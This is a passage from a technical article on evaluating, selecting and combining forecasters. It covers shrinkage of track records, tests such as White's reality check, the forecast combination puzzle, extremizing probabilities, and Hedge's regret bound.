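Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no significant contest that has used either lottery method, and they think organizers dislike random winners. Their method avoids lotteries and changes what forecasts are measured against. Suppose an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens. Under ordinary squared-error scoring, a forecaster who said 0.06 loses 0.88, although the forecast was excellent. Once the outcomes are known, WOMAC finds the combination of the other forecasters' predictions that fitted them best, such as an average of the most accurate few, and scores each person by the squared distance from that combination. If it gives 0.04, the loss is 0.0004. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted performance on further questions better than ordinary scores did. The method assumes that the other forecasters, taken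 together, are close to the truth, so it could penalize someone who is right when everyone else is wrong.

### Records that go out of date

A long, honest record can still mislead if forecasters or questions change. MacKay won his first contest with rough calculations but did much worse once his colleagues began using data from FIFA and UEFA, football's governing bodies. His skill may not have fallen, since a forecaster's ranking also depends on how well the others do. Skill sometimes lasts, as it did for the top performers in a series of geopolitical tournaments.

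*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) isolated the effect of changing questions by testing 19 versions of open-source language models on 12 sets of dated tasks, such as classifying patents or answering questions about the news. A finished model does not change, so any change in its accuracy from one year's tasks to the next comes from the tasks. Older scores predicted the next year's scores less accurately than recent ones did. Predictions based on only the latest year's score had an average error about a third lower than predictions based on the average of all past years.

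They then used the scores to choose a model for the next period. Their "selection regret" is the accuracy of the model that was best for that period in hindsight minus the accuracy of the model chosen. With yearly data, methods that gave more weight to recent scores, or extrapolated the trend, roughly halved the share of choices with a regret above two percentage points. With monthly data, using only the latest score predicted accuracy better but did not lead to better choices. Much of the improvement in prediction came from errors that all the models shared, which don't affect their ranking. Old scores may therefore give a poor estimate of a forecaster's future accuracy but still identify the best forecaster.

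An old evaluation can be useless for choosing between models. Thomas and colleagues trained pairs of models, one on all the available web text and one on only the last five years of it, and tested whether past evaluations could predict which would do better the following year. The most recent evaluation identified the better model in 97% of cases across three kinds of text. On general web text, a five-year-old evaluation was right only 51% of the time, which is about chance. On biomedical and scientific papers, old evaluations were about as reliable as new ones.

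Relying on recent results gives luck more influence, because the record is shorter. Thomas and colleagues could discard old data because most of their tasks had thousands of examples a year, but someone choosing between human forecasters who each answer 50 questions a year usually has too little data to do the same. The method learning theorists call follow-the-leader picks the forecaster with the best whole record after each question, but it can switch back and forth between two who are nearly tied.

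### Different scoring, different winner

The next questions can also differ in kind from the last ones. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared 24 forecasting methods and one simple reference method at the firm where they work, an online marketplace that connects businesses with repair technicians. They used 67 months of spending data from 1,887 business customers. The firm's existing method took each customer's spending in the same month of the previous year and adjusted it for recent growth.

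On total spending, the firm's method ranked 2nd of 19, and no other was significantly better. On individual customers it ranked 23rd of 25, and 19 of the 24 others beat it significantly. The comparison on totals had fewer methods because some work only on many series at once. With the same 19 methods and the same dates in both comparisons, it ranked 2nd and 17th. In a typical month total spending moved by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's spending moved by 32%. Individual ups and downs largely cancel in the total, which leaves a smooth seasonal series that almost any method can forecast. Most of the drop in rank had already happened when Islam and Mohammed divided the customers into just five groups, where the method ranked between 12th and 14th of 19, depending on the loss.

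They found the same pattern in M5, a public dataset of sales at Walmart stores. A method like the firm's came 1st of 7 on total sales and last on individual products in individual stores. In Australian tourism data, where even the small series are smooth, only one of the six rival methods was significantly better than it on individual series. A method's good record on totals may be a poor guide to how well it forecasts single customers, particularly if their spending is erratic.

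The best method also depended on the type of customer. Three different methods came first across four classes of customer, grouped by how regularly and evenly they bought. For customers who bought only occasionally, ranking the methods by their forecast ranges gave an order almost unrelated to ranking them by their single best guesses, with a rank correlation of 0.02. The two rankings mostly agreed on the M5 data, so this result may be specific to the firm.

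### How much a selection rule gained

Islam and Mohammed also measured what their firm gets from choosing a method separately for each customer. Their rule tests every method on earlier periods of the customer's history, drops those with too few results or too much bias, and averages the forecasts of the best three. They applied the rule at successive past dates, using only data from before each date, and scored six months of forecasts each time.

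Their floor is the loss from always using the firm's existing method, and their ceiling is the loss from using, for each customer and date, the single method that turned out best. On a squared-error measure scaled to each customer's spending, the floor was 0.946, the rule 0.724 and the ceiling 0.540. The rule therefore covered 0.222 of a possible 0.406, or 55%. On the M5 data, the same rule covered 64.7%. (Their first analysis had shown the rule doing much worse than the floor, because they had accidentally divided its errors by a smaller number than everyone else's.)

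Both figures depend on the floor and the ceiling. The floor was a method that is easy to beat, as it ranked 23rd of 25 on individual customers and last of 7 on the M5 data. The ceiling is the best choice for each question in hindsight, which includes luck that no rule could capture.

It is more informative to compare the firm's rule with using a single method for all customers. DeepAR, a neural network trained on all the customers together, had the lowest average loss of the 25 methods. Using it for everyone, with the existing method filling in where a customer's history was too short, would have covered 52% of the distance. The best method that could forecast every customer would have covered 54%, for a loss of about 0.727. Nobody could have known in advance that these two would do so well, because the ranking came from the same period. They are close to the best single forecaster in hindsight,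 and the firm's rule did slightly better than both without hindsight, so its regret against them was slightly negative. But the rule averaged three methods, so the result does not show that picking a single method for each customer would have done as well.

### When selection works

Selecting the past winner still works when the gaps between forecasters are large compared with the noise in their records, and when skill and questions stay much the same. Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose true values are equally spaced and whose estimates have independent errors. These figures correct their original paper on the optimizer's curse, where a mistake in the simulation had made the disappointment look too small.

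| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard errors | Chance of picking the best | Average disappointment, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

If records have a standard error of 0.025, forecasters two standard errors apart might have expected losses of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. Gaps that wide are common between good and bad forecasters but rare among good ones, so a record is more useful for ruling out the worst members of a pool than for finding the best. Rankings based on long records can be very stable. Islam and Mohammed ranked methods on individual customers using 11,516 sets of six-month forecasts. When they redrew the customers at random 2,000 times, the firm's existing method came 23rd in 1,992 of the draws. The order also hardly changed when they forecast twelve months ahead instead of six.

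### Shrinking records and testing winners

People who choose by track record can protect themselves by shrinking each record towards the pool's average. If R is a forecaster's record and m the average for the pool, the shrunk estimate is

m + λ(R − m), where λ = τ² / (τ² + s²).

τ is the standard deviation of the forecasters' expected losses, and s is the standard error of the record. If everyone is equally skilled, τ is 0, λ is 0 and every estimate becomes the pool's average, which is the right answer for the ten equal forecasters. As a record grows, s falls towards 0, λ approaches 1 and the record stands almost unchanged.

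Shrinking can change the choice when some records are longer than others. In a pool with m = 0.20 and τ = 0.02, D might have a loss of 0.160 over 36 questions and E a loss of 0.175 over 400. D's λ is 0.39 and E's is 0.88, so the estimates are 0.184 for D and 0.178 for E, which makes E the better choice despite D's better record. Short records vary more, so they tend to fill both the top and the bottom of a ranking. Arbuzov (2026) lists this pattern in *Decision System Engineering* among the effects of selecting on noisy scores.

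If all the records are equally long, shrinking moves them all in proportion, so the winner stays the same and only the prediction of how well it will do improves. Hu and Tang's results with their self-improving AI systems fit this. With 16 test items, shrinking cut the average overstatement of the winners' advantage from 5.0 points to 0.6, but more cautious rules for accepting a new version did not reliably produce better systems than keeping whatever scored highest. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, uncorrected selection was also best at limiting the loss from a wrong choice. Corrections gave better estimates of the winner's value when the options were similar, and were unnecessary when the differences were large.

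The formula depends on τ, which nobody observes. An analyst can estimate τ² by subtracting s² from the variance of the records, but with only five or ten forecasters the estimate will be rough. Ben-Haim considers this the main difficulty with Smith and Winkler's remedy, a more general version of the same calculation.

An ordinary statistical test of whether a forecaster beat chance is valid for one named in advance but too lenient for one picked because it came first. Suppose an ordinary forecaster's expected loss is known to be 0.20, with a standard error of 0.025. One such forecaster would have an observed loss of 0.159 or lower by luck only 5% of the time. Among ten, the chance that at least one does this well is 40%. The best of ten would need a loss of about 0.136 or lower to pass a test at the 5% level.

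Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, uses the data to estimate how much the best of many forecasters could beat a benchmark by luck. The analyst chooses a benchmark forecaster and calculates each other forecaster's average improvement on it. The test statistic is the largest of these improvements. The analyst then resamples blocks of consecutive periods thousands of times, keeping all the forecasters' losses for a given period together, and subtracts each forecaster's original improvement from the resampled one. This removes any real advantage and leaves only noise. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the largest remaining improvement exceeds the test statistic. The test has to include every forecaster tried, even those discarded along the way. Including many very poor forecasters makes the test less likely to detect a real winner, but Peter Hansen's later version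 reduces this problem.

The model confidence set, which Hansen published with Asger Lunde and James Nason in 2011, needs no benchmark. It tests whether all the forecasters in the pool have the same expected loss. If the test rejects this, the procedure removes the worst forecaster and tests again, until the test no longer rejects. In large samples, the remaining set contains the best forecaster with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If only one forecaster remains, there is a good case for selecting it. With a short record, most of the pool usually remains, and the ranking of the remaining forecasters gives little reason to prefer one to another. The user can then choose the one that is easiest to run or average them all.

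## When an average beats its best member

Averaging the forecasters who survive such a test avoids choosing between them. The average can also have a lower total loss than the best of them, as it did for A and B in the four-question example. For squared error, a few lines of algebra show how much averaging gains and when that gain is enough to beat the best member.

### The spread identity

Suppose the forecasts for one question are f₁, …, f_N, their average is f̄ and the outcome is y. Each member's error has two parts:

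fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term disappears, because deviations from an average add up to zero. Rearranging leaves

(f̄ − y)² = mean of (fᵢ − y)² − mean of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The average's loss equals the members' mean loss minus their spread around the average. Krogh and Vedelsby derived this for pools of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* and called the spread "ambiguity". The identity also holds for unequal weights that add up to 1, if the mean loss and the spread are calculated with those same weights.

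In the example, A, B and C had total losses of 0.66, 0.46 and 1.23, a mean of 0.783. The three-way average had a loss of 0.630, which is that mean minus 0.153, the total spread of their forecasts over the four questions.

The spread cannot be negative, so the average's loss is never higher than the members' mean loss, which is the expected loss from picking a member at random. The average beats the best member only when the spread is larger than that member's lead over the mean. In the pool of three, B's lead was 0.323, more than twice the spread, so the average did worse than B. In the pool of A and B alone, the mean loss is 0.56 and the spread of 0.135 is larger than B's lead of 0.10, so the average beat B.

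The spread depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can calculate it before the outcome is known. The members' mean loss is at least as large as the spread, because the average's loss can't be negative. If forecasters disagree widely, their mean loss must therefore be large, though it can also be large when they agree.

More disagreement among the members helps the average only if the members lose little accuracy. Krogh and Vedelsby tried to increase disagreement by training five networks on different parts of the same 200 examples. Withholding 40 examples from each network made the members differ more, but the average's error was about the same as when every network was trained on all 200. In their other experiments, the error sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

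### How bad the second forecaster can be

The same reasoning works in advance, with expected losses. Suppose two forecasters are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. The better one's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the other's have a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between them is r. The expected squared error of the better forecaster is 1, and that of the equal-weight average is (1 + s² + 2rs)/4. The average is better when

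s² + 2rs < 3, or equivalently s < √(r² + 3) − r.

| Correlation r | Largest s at which the average still wins | Same limit as a ratio of squared errors | Average's loss if both are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 0.95 |

If two forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, their simple average can beat the better forecaster even when the weaker one's squared error is almost three times as large. At a correlation of 0.9, the weaker forecaster has to be nearly as good as the better one for the average to win, and averaging reduces squared error by at most 5%.

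Forecasters' errors are normally highly correlated, partly because a surprise nobody could have forecast affects everyone's error. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected quarterly forecasts of the US economy since 1968. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, compared 1,229 pairs of its forecasters on real GDP and found only one pair with negatively correlated errors. Few correlations were below 0.4, and the most common values were close to 1. Most pairs also had errors of similar size, so the average could often beat both members, though not by much.

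Correlated errors limit how much averaging can help, even with many forecasters. If N forecasters each have an expected squared loss of 1 and the errors of every pair have correlation r, the average's expected loss is r + (1 − r)/N. At r = 0.9, averaging three forecasters reduces the loss to 0.933, and adding more can't reduce it below 0.9.

### The best weights in theory

Equal weights are a natural choice for two equally good forecasters, but a better forecaster would seem to deserve more weight. The weight on the better one that minimizes the expected squared error, which Bates and Granger worked out in 1969, is

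w* = (s² − rs) / (1 + s² − 2rs).

If the errors are unrelated, each forecaster's weight is inversely proportional to its expected squared error. For a larger pool, the weights are w* = Σ⁻¹ι / (ι′Σ⁻¹ι), where Σ is the table of the forecasters' error variances and covariances and ι is a column of ones.

With s = 1.2 and r = 0.5, the best weight on the better forecaster is w* = 0.68, which gives an expected loss of 0.871. Equal weights give 0.910, and the better forecaster alone gives 1. Equal weights therefore achieve more than two thirds of the possible gain from combining. Using some other weight w adds (w − w*)² × Var(f₁ − f₂) to the loss, where Var(f₁ − f₂) is the variance of the difference between the forecasts. Because the error in the weight is squared, small errors increase the loss very little.

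The formula can also give negative weights. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) shows that this happens when the correlation is larger than the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. With s = 1.3 and r = 0.9, the better forecaster gets a weight of 1.49 and the worse one −0.49. The worse forecaster's errors are then mostly larger versions of the better one's, so subtracting some of its forecast cancels part of the shared error. The expected loss falls from 1 for the better forecaster alone to 0.917, while equal weights would raise it to 1.26. But an analyst who has misjudged the correlation may be subtracting a useful forecast.

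### The forecast combination puzzle

Nobody knows the true variances and correlations, so analysts estimate them from past errors. The resulting weights often do worse than equal weights on new questions. Statisticians call this the forecast combination puzzle, a name that Weiss and colleagues trace to a 2004 paper by James Stock and Mark Watson.

Elliott took 9,015 groups of three forecasters from the survey who had forecast at least 15 of the same quarters, and estimated the best weights on the first two thirds of each group's record. The estimated weights always beat the average on that stretch, because they are the best fixed mix in hindsight. On the final third, the average beat them in more than half of the groups.

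There are three main explanations, and they lead to different predictions.

#### Errors in estimating the weights

An estimated weight varies with the sample it comes from. Claeskens and colleagues show that this variability adds Var(w) × Var(f₁ − f₂) to the expected squared error if the estimate is right on average and independent of the forecasts it will combine. Under those conditions, estimated weights beat equal weights only if the standard deviation of the estimate is smaller than the distance between the optimal weight w* and one half. In the example with s = 1.2 and r = 0.5, that distance is 0.18, so an analyst whose estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.2 would do better with the plain average.

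Weights are usually estimated from the same data as the forecasts, which can bias the combined forecast even when every member is unbiased. Claeskens and colleagues conclude that optimally weighted forecasts may not improve on the average, or even on the individual forecasts, when the weights have to be estimated.

Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis had already shown in 2009, using simulations, that estimation error could explain the puzzle. They recommended that anyone who estimates weights ignore the correlations between forecasters' errors and use only the size of each forecaster's past errors, which leaves fewer numbers to estimate. They also noted that, in one of Stock and Watson's examples, the average's advantage was too small to matter in practice.

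If this explanation is right, estimated weights should do better as the record grows and worse as the pool grows. Elliott and Liao's *Combining Forecasts – On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that, in the most favourable case, estimating weights for m forecasters from T past questions raises the loss by a fraction (m − 1)/T. For the two forecasters above, the estimated weights therefore need at least 23 past questions to beat the average. With seven forecasters and 100 questions, the loss rises by 6%.

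#### Little to gain even from perfect weights

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the possible gain is also small. Elliott and Liao found that it usually is. Based on the survey, they simulated pools in which the forecasters were equally accurate, their errors had no negative correlations and no optimal weight was negative. Perfect weights would usually have reduced the loss by less than 5%. In nearly all pools of seven, the expected increase in loss from estimating the weights on 100 past questions was greater than the possible gain. With 200 questions, or 50 years of quarterly forecasts, this was still true in 90% of them.

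Equal weights are optimal if the sum of a forecaster's error variance and its error covariances with the other members is the same for every forecaster. Many pools meet this condition even though their correlations differ. Optimal weights improve most on equal weights when one forecaster or a small group is much better than the others, or when errors are negatively correlated. They also help when several members are near copies of one another, because equal weights then count the same opinion several times.

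This explanation predicts that even a very good way of estimating weights will gain little. Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, trained a neural network to forecast simulated series, each a mixture of two common types of statistical model. They compared it with the plain average of two networks, one trained on each type. Across six sets of real yearly and quarterly series, the network trained on mixtures was more accurate on 48% to 59% of the series, depending on the set. These shares don't measure the size of the wins, but a method with much better weights should have won more often.

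*From Many Models, One* (2025), a study of macroeconomic forecasting, points out that Elliott and Liao assume the forecasts are unbiased. If some forecasters are always too high, correcting them could gain more than the 5% figure suggests.

#### Relations that change

The best weights can also change over time. Clemen and Winkler suggested this in 1986, and Michael Clements and David Hendry later studied what happens when the economy shifts suddenly and every model is somewhat wrong. Suppose the best weight on one of two forecasters is 0.8 in calm years and 0.2 in recessions. A regression on a long record with equal amounts of both would give a weight near 0.5, which is too low in calm years and too high in recessions. Weights estimated only from recent data follow the change better but have more estimation error.

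Under this explanation, a longer record would not necessarily help. The survey gives weak evidence that it helps somewhat. The average won in more than half of the groups in the earlier comparison, which required 15 shared quarters, and in about half in Elliott and Liao's later one, which required more than 40. But the two studies also covered different years, which could explain the difference.

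Forecast errors can persist, so a forecast that was too low last quarter is likely to be too low again. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports that adjusting for this makes the theoretically optimal weights competitive with equal ones. The same correction can improve a single forecaster or any other combination, so some of the gain doesn't come from the choice of weights.

### Limiting how far the weights can move

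A compromise is to estimate the weights but constrain them. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) reviews the usual constraints. Making the weights sum to 1 keeps the combination unbiased if every member is unbiased. Keeping each weight between 0 and 1 assumes that every forecast is useful, and rules out the large positive and negative weights that highly correlated forecasters tend to produce. Imposing both constraints has the same effect as reducing some of the estimated variances and covariances before calculating the weights.

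Limits on the weights can't improve the fit to past data. But Weiss and colleagues say that weights with both limits often do better on new data than unrestricted regression weights, especially when the forecasts are highly correlated. Unrestricted weights can change a lot when the sample changes slightly.

Another method, which Francis Diebold and Peter Pauly proposed in 1990, sets each weight between its estimated value and an equal weight. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) instead pulls the weights towards a set of starting weights, usually based on each forecaster's past accuracy. A penalty setting controls how strong this pull is. The method also reduces the weight of any current forecast that is far from the others. If the starting weights are equal, it shrinks towards equal weights.

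Su and colleagues prove that, as the number of forecasters grows, their method's error approaches its minimum at the same rate as the plain average's. The extra flexibility therefore does little harm in very large pools, but the proof doesn't show that it helps. The evidence that it helps comes from tests on Walmart sales and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, where the method beat the plain average and several methods based on past records. The method did best when past and current forecasts had about equal influence. Su and colleagues acknowledge that someone who disagrees with the crowd may have private information, which is one reason they don't rely on current forecasts alone.

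*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Lee and Lee, 2025) starts from the plain average and adds only the patterns in the individual forecasts that improve on it.

### Why averaged probabilities are too timid

The Brier score is a squared error, so the spread identity also applies to probabilities. But the average of several calibrated forecasters' probabilities is usually too close to the middle. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which they give a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

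Suppose an event happens half the time, and two forecasters each have an independent clue that points the right way 80% of the time. Each says 0.8 or 0.2, and both are calibrated. Both clues are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04, so when both forecasters say 0.8, the event happens 0.64/0.68, or 94%, of the time. Their average is still 0.8, because each forecast reflects only one clue, and averaging does not add the extra confidence that the two clues together justify.

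Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that any average of different calibrated forecasts with positive weights is uncalibrated and underconfident.

Extremizing corrects this by moving the average away from 0.5. A common formula turns an average of p into

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where a is greater than 1. With a = 2, an average of 0.8 becomes 0.94, which is exactly right here. The expected Brier score is 0.160 for each forecaster alone, 0.131 for the average and 0.118 for the extremized average.

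The right value of a depends on how much information the forecasters share. If both had seen the same clue, 0.8 would already be correct, and extremizing would raise the loss from 0.160 to 0.180. Extremizing can also do harm if the forecasters are overconfident, since averaging then makes their forecasts usefully more cautious. Estimating a from past questions brings back the problem of short records, although there is only one number to estimate instead of a weight for every forecaster.

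Linear pooling averages the forecasters' probabilities, while logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of their odds. If one forecaster says 0.5 and another says 0.99, the linear pool gives 0.745 and the logarithmic pool gives 0.909, because odds of 99 to 1 are a much stronger forecast than the distance between 0.99 and 0.5 suggests. If one forecaster says exactly 0, the logarithmic pool is 0 whatever the others say, unless one of them says 1, which leaves the pool undefined. In a linear pool, a 0 only pulls the average down. Logarithmic pooling does not fix timidity by itself, since in the example with two clues it also gives 0.8 when both forecasters say 0.8.

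Logarithmic pooling has its own version of the spread identity, for log loss. For two forecasters with equal weights, the pool's log loss is their mean log loss minus −ln Z, where

Z = √(p₁p₂) + √((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)).

Z is 1 when the two forecasts agree and smaller when they disagree. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.99, −ln Z is 0.256. If the event happens, the mean log loss of the two forecasts is 0.352, and the logarithmic pool's loss is 0.256 lower, at 0.096. *Combining Predictors* describes the general form, which came from joint work with Anders Krogh. A linear pool's log loss is also never higher than the mean loss of its members, but the size of its advantage depends on the outcome as well as the forecasts.

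### One bad member

The obvious objection to equal weights is that a bad forecaster drags the average down, as C did in the example.

Whether a new member helps depends on its errors and on how they relate to the errors of the existing average. Let V be the expected squared error of an average of N forecasters, v that of the newcomer, and c the covariance between their errors, all for unbiased forecasts. Adding the newcomer with an equal share reduces the loss if

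v + 2Nc < (2N + 1)V.

With N = 1, this reduces to the two-forecaster condition. If the errors are unrelated, adding a fifth forecaster improves an average of four as long as the newcomer's squared error is less than nine times the average's. If the newcomer's errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the average's, their standard deviation can be only about 9% larger. A poor forecaster can therefore be worth including, but only if its mistakes differ from everyone else's.

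One reply to the objection is to limit the influence of extreme forecasts. Suppose five people forecast sales of 180, 195, 205, 210 and 2,100, the last because of a typing error. The plain average is 578, while the median is 205. A trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts, is 203.3. A winsorized mean, which replaces them with the next highest and next lowest, is 203. None of these methods requires the forecasters' track records. Su and colleagues cite work by Victor Jose and Robert Winkler showing that trimmed and winsorized means beat the plain average, especially when forecasts vary widely.

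These methods protect against extreme forecasts but not against forecasters who are often wrong. C's forecast was the median on questions 1 and 4. The median's total loss over the four questions was 0.77, worse than the plain average's 0.630. The median also ignores much of the information in a well-behaved pool. If errors are independent and normally distributed, its expected squared error in a large pool is about 57% higher than the average's.

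The alternative is to drop weak members. David Budescu and Eva Chen's method compares the average's record with and without each forecaster, and drops those who made it worse. Just before question 4, it would have dropped C, who had made the average worse over the first three questions, and kept A and B, who had each made it better. Dropping C at that point uses no hindsight, unlike leaving C out from the start, and would have cut the loss on question 4 from 0.134 to 0.123.

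Elliott and Liao tested a version that looks for the subset of forecasters whose plain average has the best record. They simulated pools of eight forecasters with 100 past questions.

| Method | Two forecasters deserve all the weight | Seven forecasters deserve all the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect weights | 1.500 | 1.143 |
| Average of the best subset on record | 1.530 | 1.214 |
| Weights estimated by regression | 1.614 | 1.230 |
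| Regression weights shrunk towards equal weights | 1.702 | 1.155 |
| Average of all eight | 1.735 | 1.156 |

If six of the eight forecasters add nothing, searching for the right subset recovers most of the possible gain. If only one adds nothing, the search does more harm than good, because it sometimes drops useful forecasters whose records happened to be poor. Shrinking hardly improves on the plain average in either case.

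### Averaging price forecasts for a battery

Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, tested an equal-weight average against methods trained for one specific decision. A battery operator in India's day-ahead electricity market forecasts the next day's 96 quarter-hourly prices, then plans when to charge and sell. The study measures decision regret, the profit lost compared with knowing the prices in advance, in lakhs (100,000s) of rupees a year for a one-megawatt battery.

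The average combined three statistical forecasts: a regression, a LASSO (a regression that drops weak inputs) and gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees). The competing methods used decision-focused learning, which trains a forecast on both its accuracy and the profit it leads to. Mukherjee and Panda tuned them on one year of data, tested everything on the next 1,158 days, and later ran another test on 53 new days.

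| Method | Regret on the 1,158 days | Regret on the 53 new days |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three statistical forecasts | 2.43 | 2.90 |
| LASSO | 2.71 | 2.90 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.94 | 3.70 |
| Regression | 3.17 | 2.67 |
| Decision-focused neural network | 2.90 | 3.32 |
| Decision-focused linear model | 3.10 | 3.12 |

On the longer test, the average beat all three of its members, although the spread identity does not guarantee that an average will even match its mean member when the loss is lost profit. Mukherjee and Panda gave the decision-focused methods an unfair advantage by choosing their settings in hindsight, on the test days themselves, but the methods' regret hardly changed, at 2.89 for the neural network and 3.09 for the linear model. Weights based on past profit or past squared error did not beat equal weights. Adding the neural network to the average reduced regret by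 only 0.04, which could have been chance.

The average also had a small hindsight advantage, because Mukherjee and Panda first found it in exploratory work that included the test days. On the 53 new days, which avoid this problem, the plain regression did best, with a regret of 2.67 against the average's 2.90. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the period was unusual, with prices at the legal maximum 62% of the time instead of 17%. Even on the longer test, the average's lead over the best decision-focused method was only about 0.7% of the profit that perfect foresight would have earned.

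## Weights that learn from the record

An analyst who trains weights on past data assumes that the forecasters' errors will keep the same pattern. Some online weighting rules provably limit regret against the best single forecaster, even if every pattern in the data stops holding.

### Following the leader

The simplest online rule is follow-the-leader, which starts with the average forecast and then uses whichever forecaster has the best record so far. Its loss on the four-question example was 0.86, compared with 0.63 for equal weights.

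It can do much worse than that. Suppose one weather forecaster says "rain" every day and another says "dry" every day. A wrong forecast loses 1 point and a right one loses nothing. On day 1 it drizzles, and "dry" loses half a point. After that, dry days and rainy days alternate.

| Day | Weather | Total loss of "rain" | Total loss of "dry" | Leader for the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drizzle | 0 | 0.5 | "rain" |
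| 2 | Dry | 1 | 0.5 | "dry" |
| 3 | Rain | 1 | 1.5 | "rain" |
| 4 | Dry | 2 | 1.5 | "dry" |

From day 2, the leader is wrong every day. Over 1,000 days, follow-the-leader loses about 999 and each forecaster loses about 500, so the regret of follow-the-leader is about 500. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) uses this sequence of losses as the rule's worst case.

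A small change at the start removes the problem. Suppose it rains on the first two days, and after that dry and rainy days alternate. "Rain" then stays one or two points ahead, so follow-the-leader never switches, and its regret over the 1,000 days is 0.5.

De Rooij and colleagues prove that if every loss is between 0 and 1, follow-the-leader's regret is at most the number of times the lead changes, counting the first round as one change. The rule therefore does well when one forecaster is clearly the best and badly when two are nearly tied.

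### Exponential weights

Hedge is a rule that shifts weight gradually instead of all at once. Freund and Schapire, in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, developed it from Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm. It works as follows:

1. Give every forecaster a weight of 1.
2. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, and use the results to average the forecasts.
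3. When the outcome is known, multiply each forecaster's weight by exp(−η × loss).
4. Go back to step 2 for the next question.

η is the learning rate. With η = 1, a loss of 0.1 multiplies a weight by 0.90 and a loss of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.61. A forecaster's weight depends only on its total loss so far, L, because the repeated multiplications combine into a single factor of exp(−ηL).

If η is 0, the weights stay equal. If η is extremely large, almost all the weight goes to the leader, and Hedge becomes follow-the-leader. The table shows the regret of four rules over 1,000 days with the two weather forecasters. Each rule's daily loss is the weighted average of the two forecasters' losses.

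| Rule | Drizzle, then dry and rainy days alternate | Two rainy days, then dry and rainy days alternate | Rain every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (η = 0) | 0.25 | 1 | 500 |
| Hedge with η = 0.074 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hedge with η = 1 | 123 | 75 | 1 |
| Follow-the-leader | 500 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Equal weights and follow-the-leader each do very well on some sequences and very badly on others. Hedge with η = 0.074 is never the best of the four, but its regret never exceeds about 10.

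Hedge also works when averaging the options is impossible, such as when a firm must buy one of two machines. It then picks an option at random, using the weights as probabilities, and the limit below applies to its expected loss.

### A limit that holds for any sequence

The proof of the limit on Hedge's regret tracks the sum of the weights before rescaling. If Hedge loses a lot, the forecasters with most of the weight must have lost a lot, so the sum must have shrunk a lot. But the sum can never fall below the best forecaster's weight, so the best forecaster's loss limits how much Hedge can lose.

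Suppose there are N forecasters and T rounds, and every loss is between 0 and 1. Let hₜ be the weighted average of the forecasters' losses in round t, H the sum of hₜ over all rounds, L* the total loss of the best forecaster, and W the sum of the weights.

1. W starts at N. At the end it is at least exp(−ηL*), because the best forecaster's weight is part of the sum.
2. In round t, W shrinks by a factor equal to the weighted average of exp(−η × loss). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded numbers, shows that this factor is at most exp(−ηhₜ + η²/8).
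3. Multiplying the factors for all T rounds gives exp(−ηL*) ≤ N × exp(−ηH + η²T/8).
4. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives H − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.
5. The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

For squared error, log loss and absolute error, the averaged forecast's loss is never greater than the weighted average of the forecasters' losses, so the limit also applies to the averaged forecast.

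Raising η shrinks the first term in step 4, (ln N)/η, and increases the second, ηT/8. The first accounts for the regret from starting with equal weights and learning slowly, and the second for the regret from reacting too strongly to losses that turn out to be noise.

None of these steps assumes anything about how the outcomes arise. Hoeffding's inequality is normally applied to random quantities, but here the weights serve as the probabilities. The limit on regret therefore holds even if an opponent who knows the rule chooses every outcome to make the regret as large as possible.

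With 10 forecasters and 100 questions, the limit is 10.7, or 0.107 per question. This limit is weak, because a difference of 0.01 in squared error per question already matters. Lowering the limit to 0.01 per question would take about 11,500 questions.

No rule could have a much lower limit on regret for every loss of this kind. If ten people call 100 tennis matches by tossing coins, the best of them will be wrong about 42 times on average. Any rule that combines or selects their calls will be wrong 50 times on average, so its expected regret is about 8.

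### Why curved losses do better

Step 2 of the proof adds η²/8 in every round because it treats Hedge's loss as the average of the forecasters' losses. Under squared error, the spread identity shows that the averaged forecast has a lower loss than this average whenever the forecasters disagree.

This makes a much stronger limit possible. If forecasts and outcomes are between 0 and 1 and η is at most 1/2, the curve exp(−η(p − y)²) bends downwards as p changes. Its value at the averaged forecast is therefore at least the weighted average of its values at the separate forecasts, which is exactly the factor by which W shrinks. The extra η²/8 disappears, and step 4 becomes

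regret ≤ (ln N)/η.

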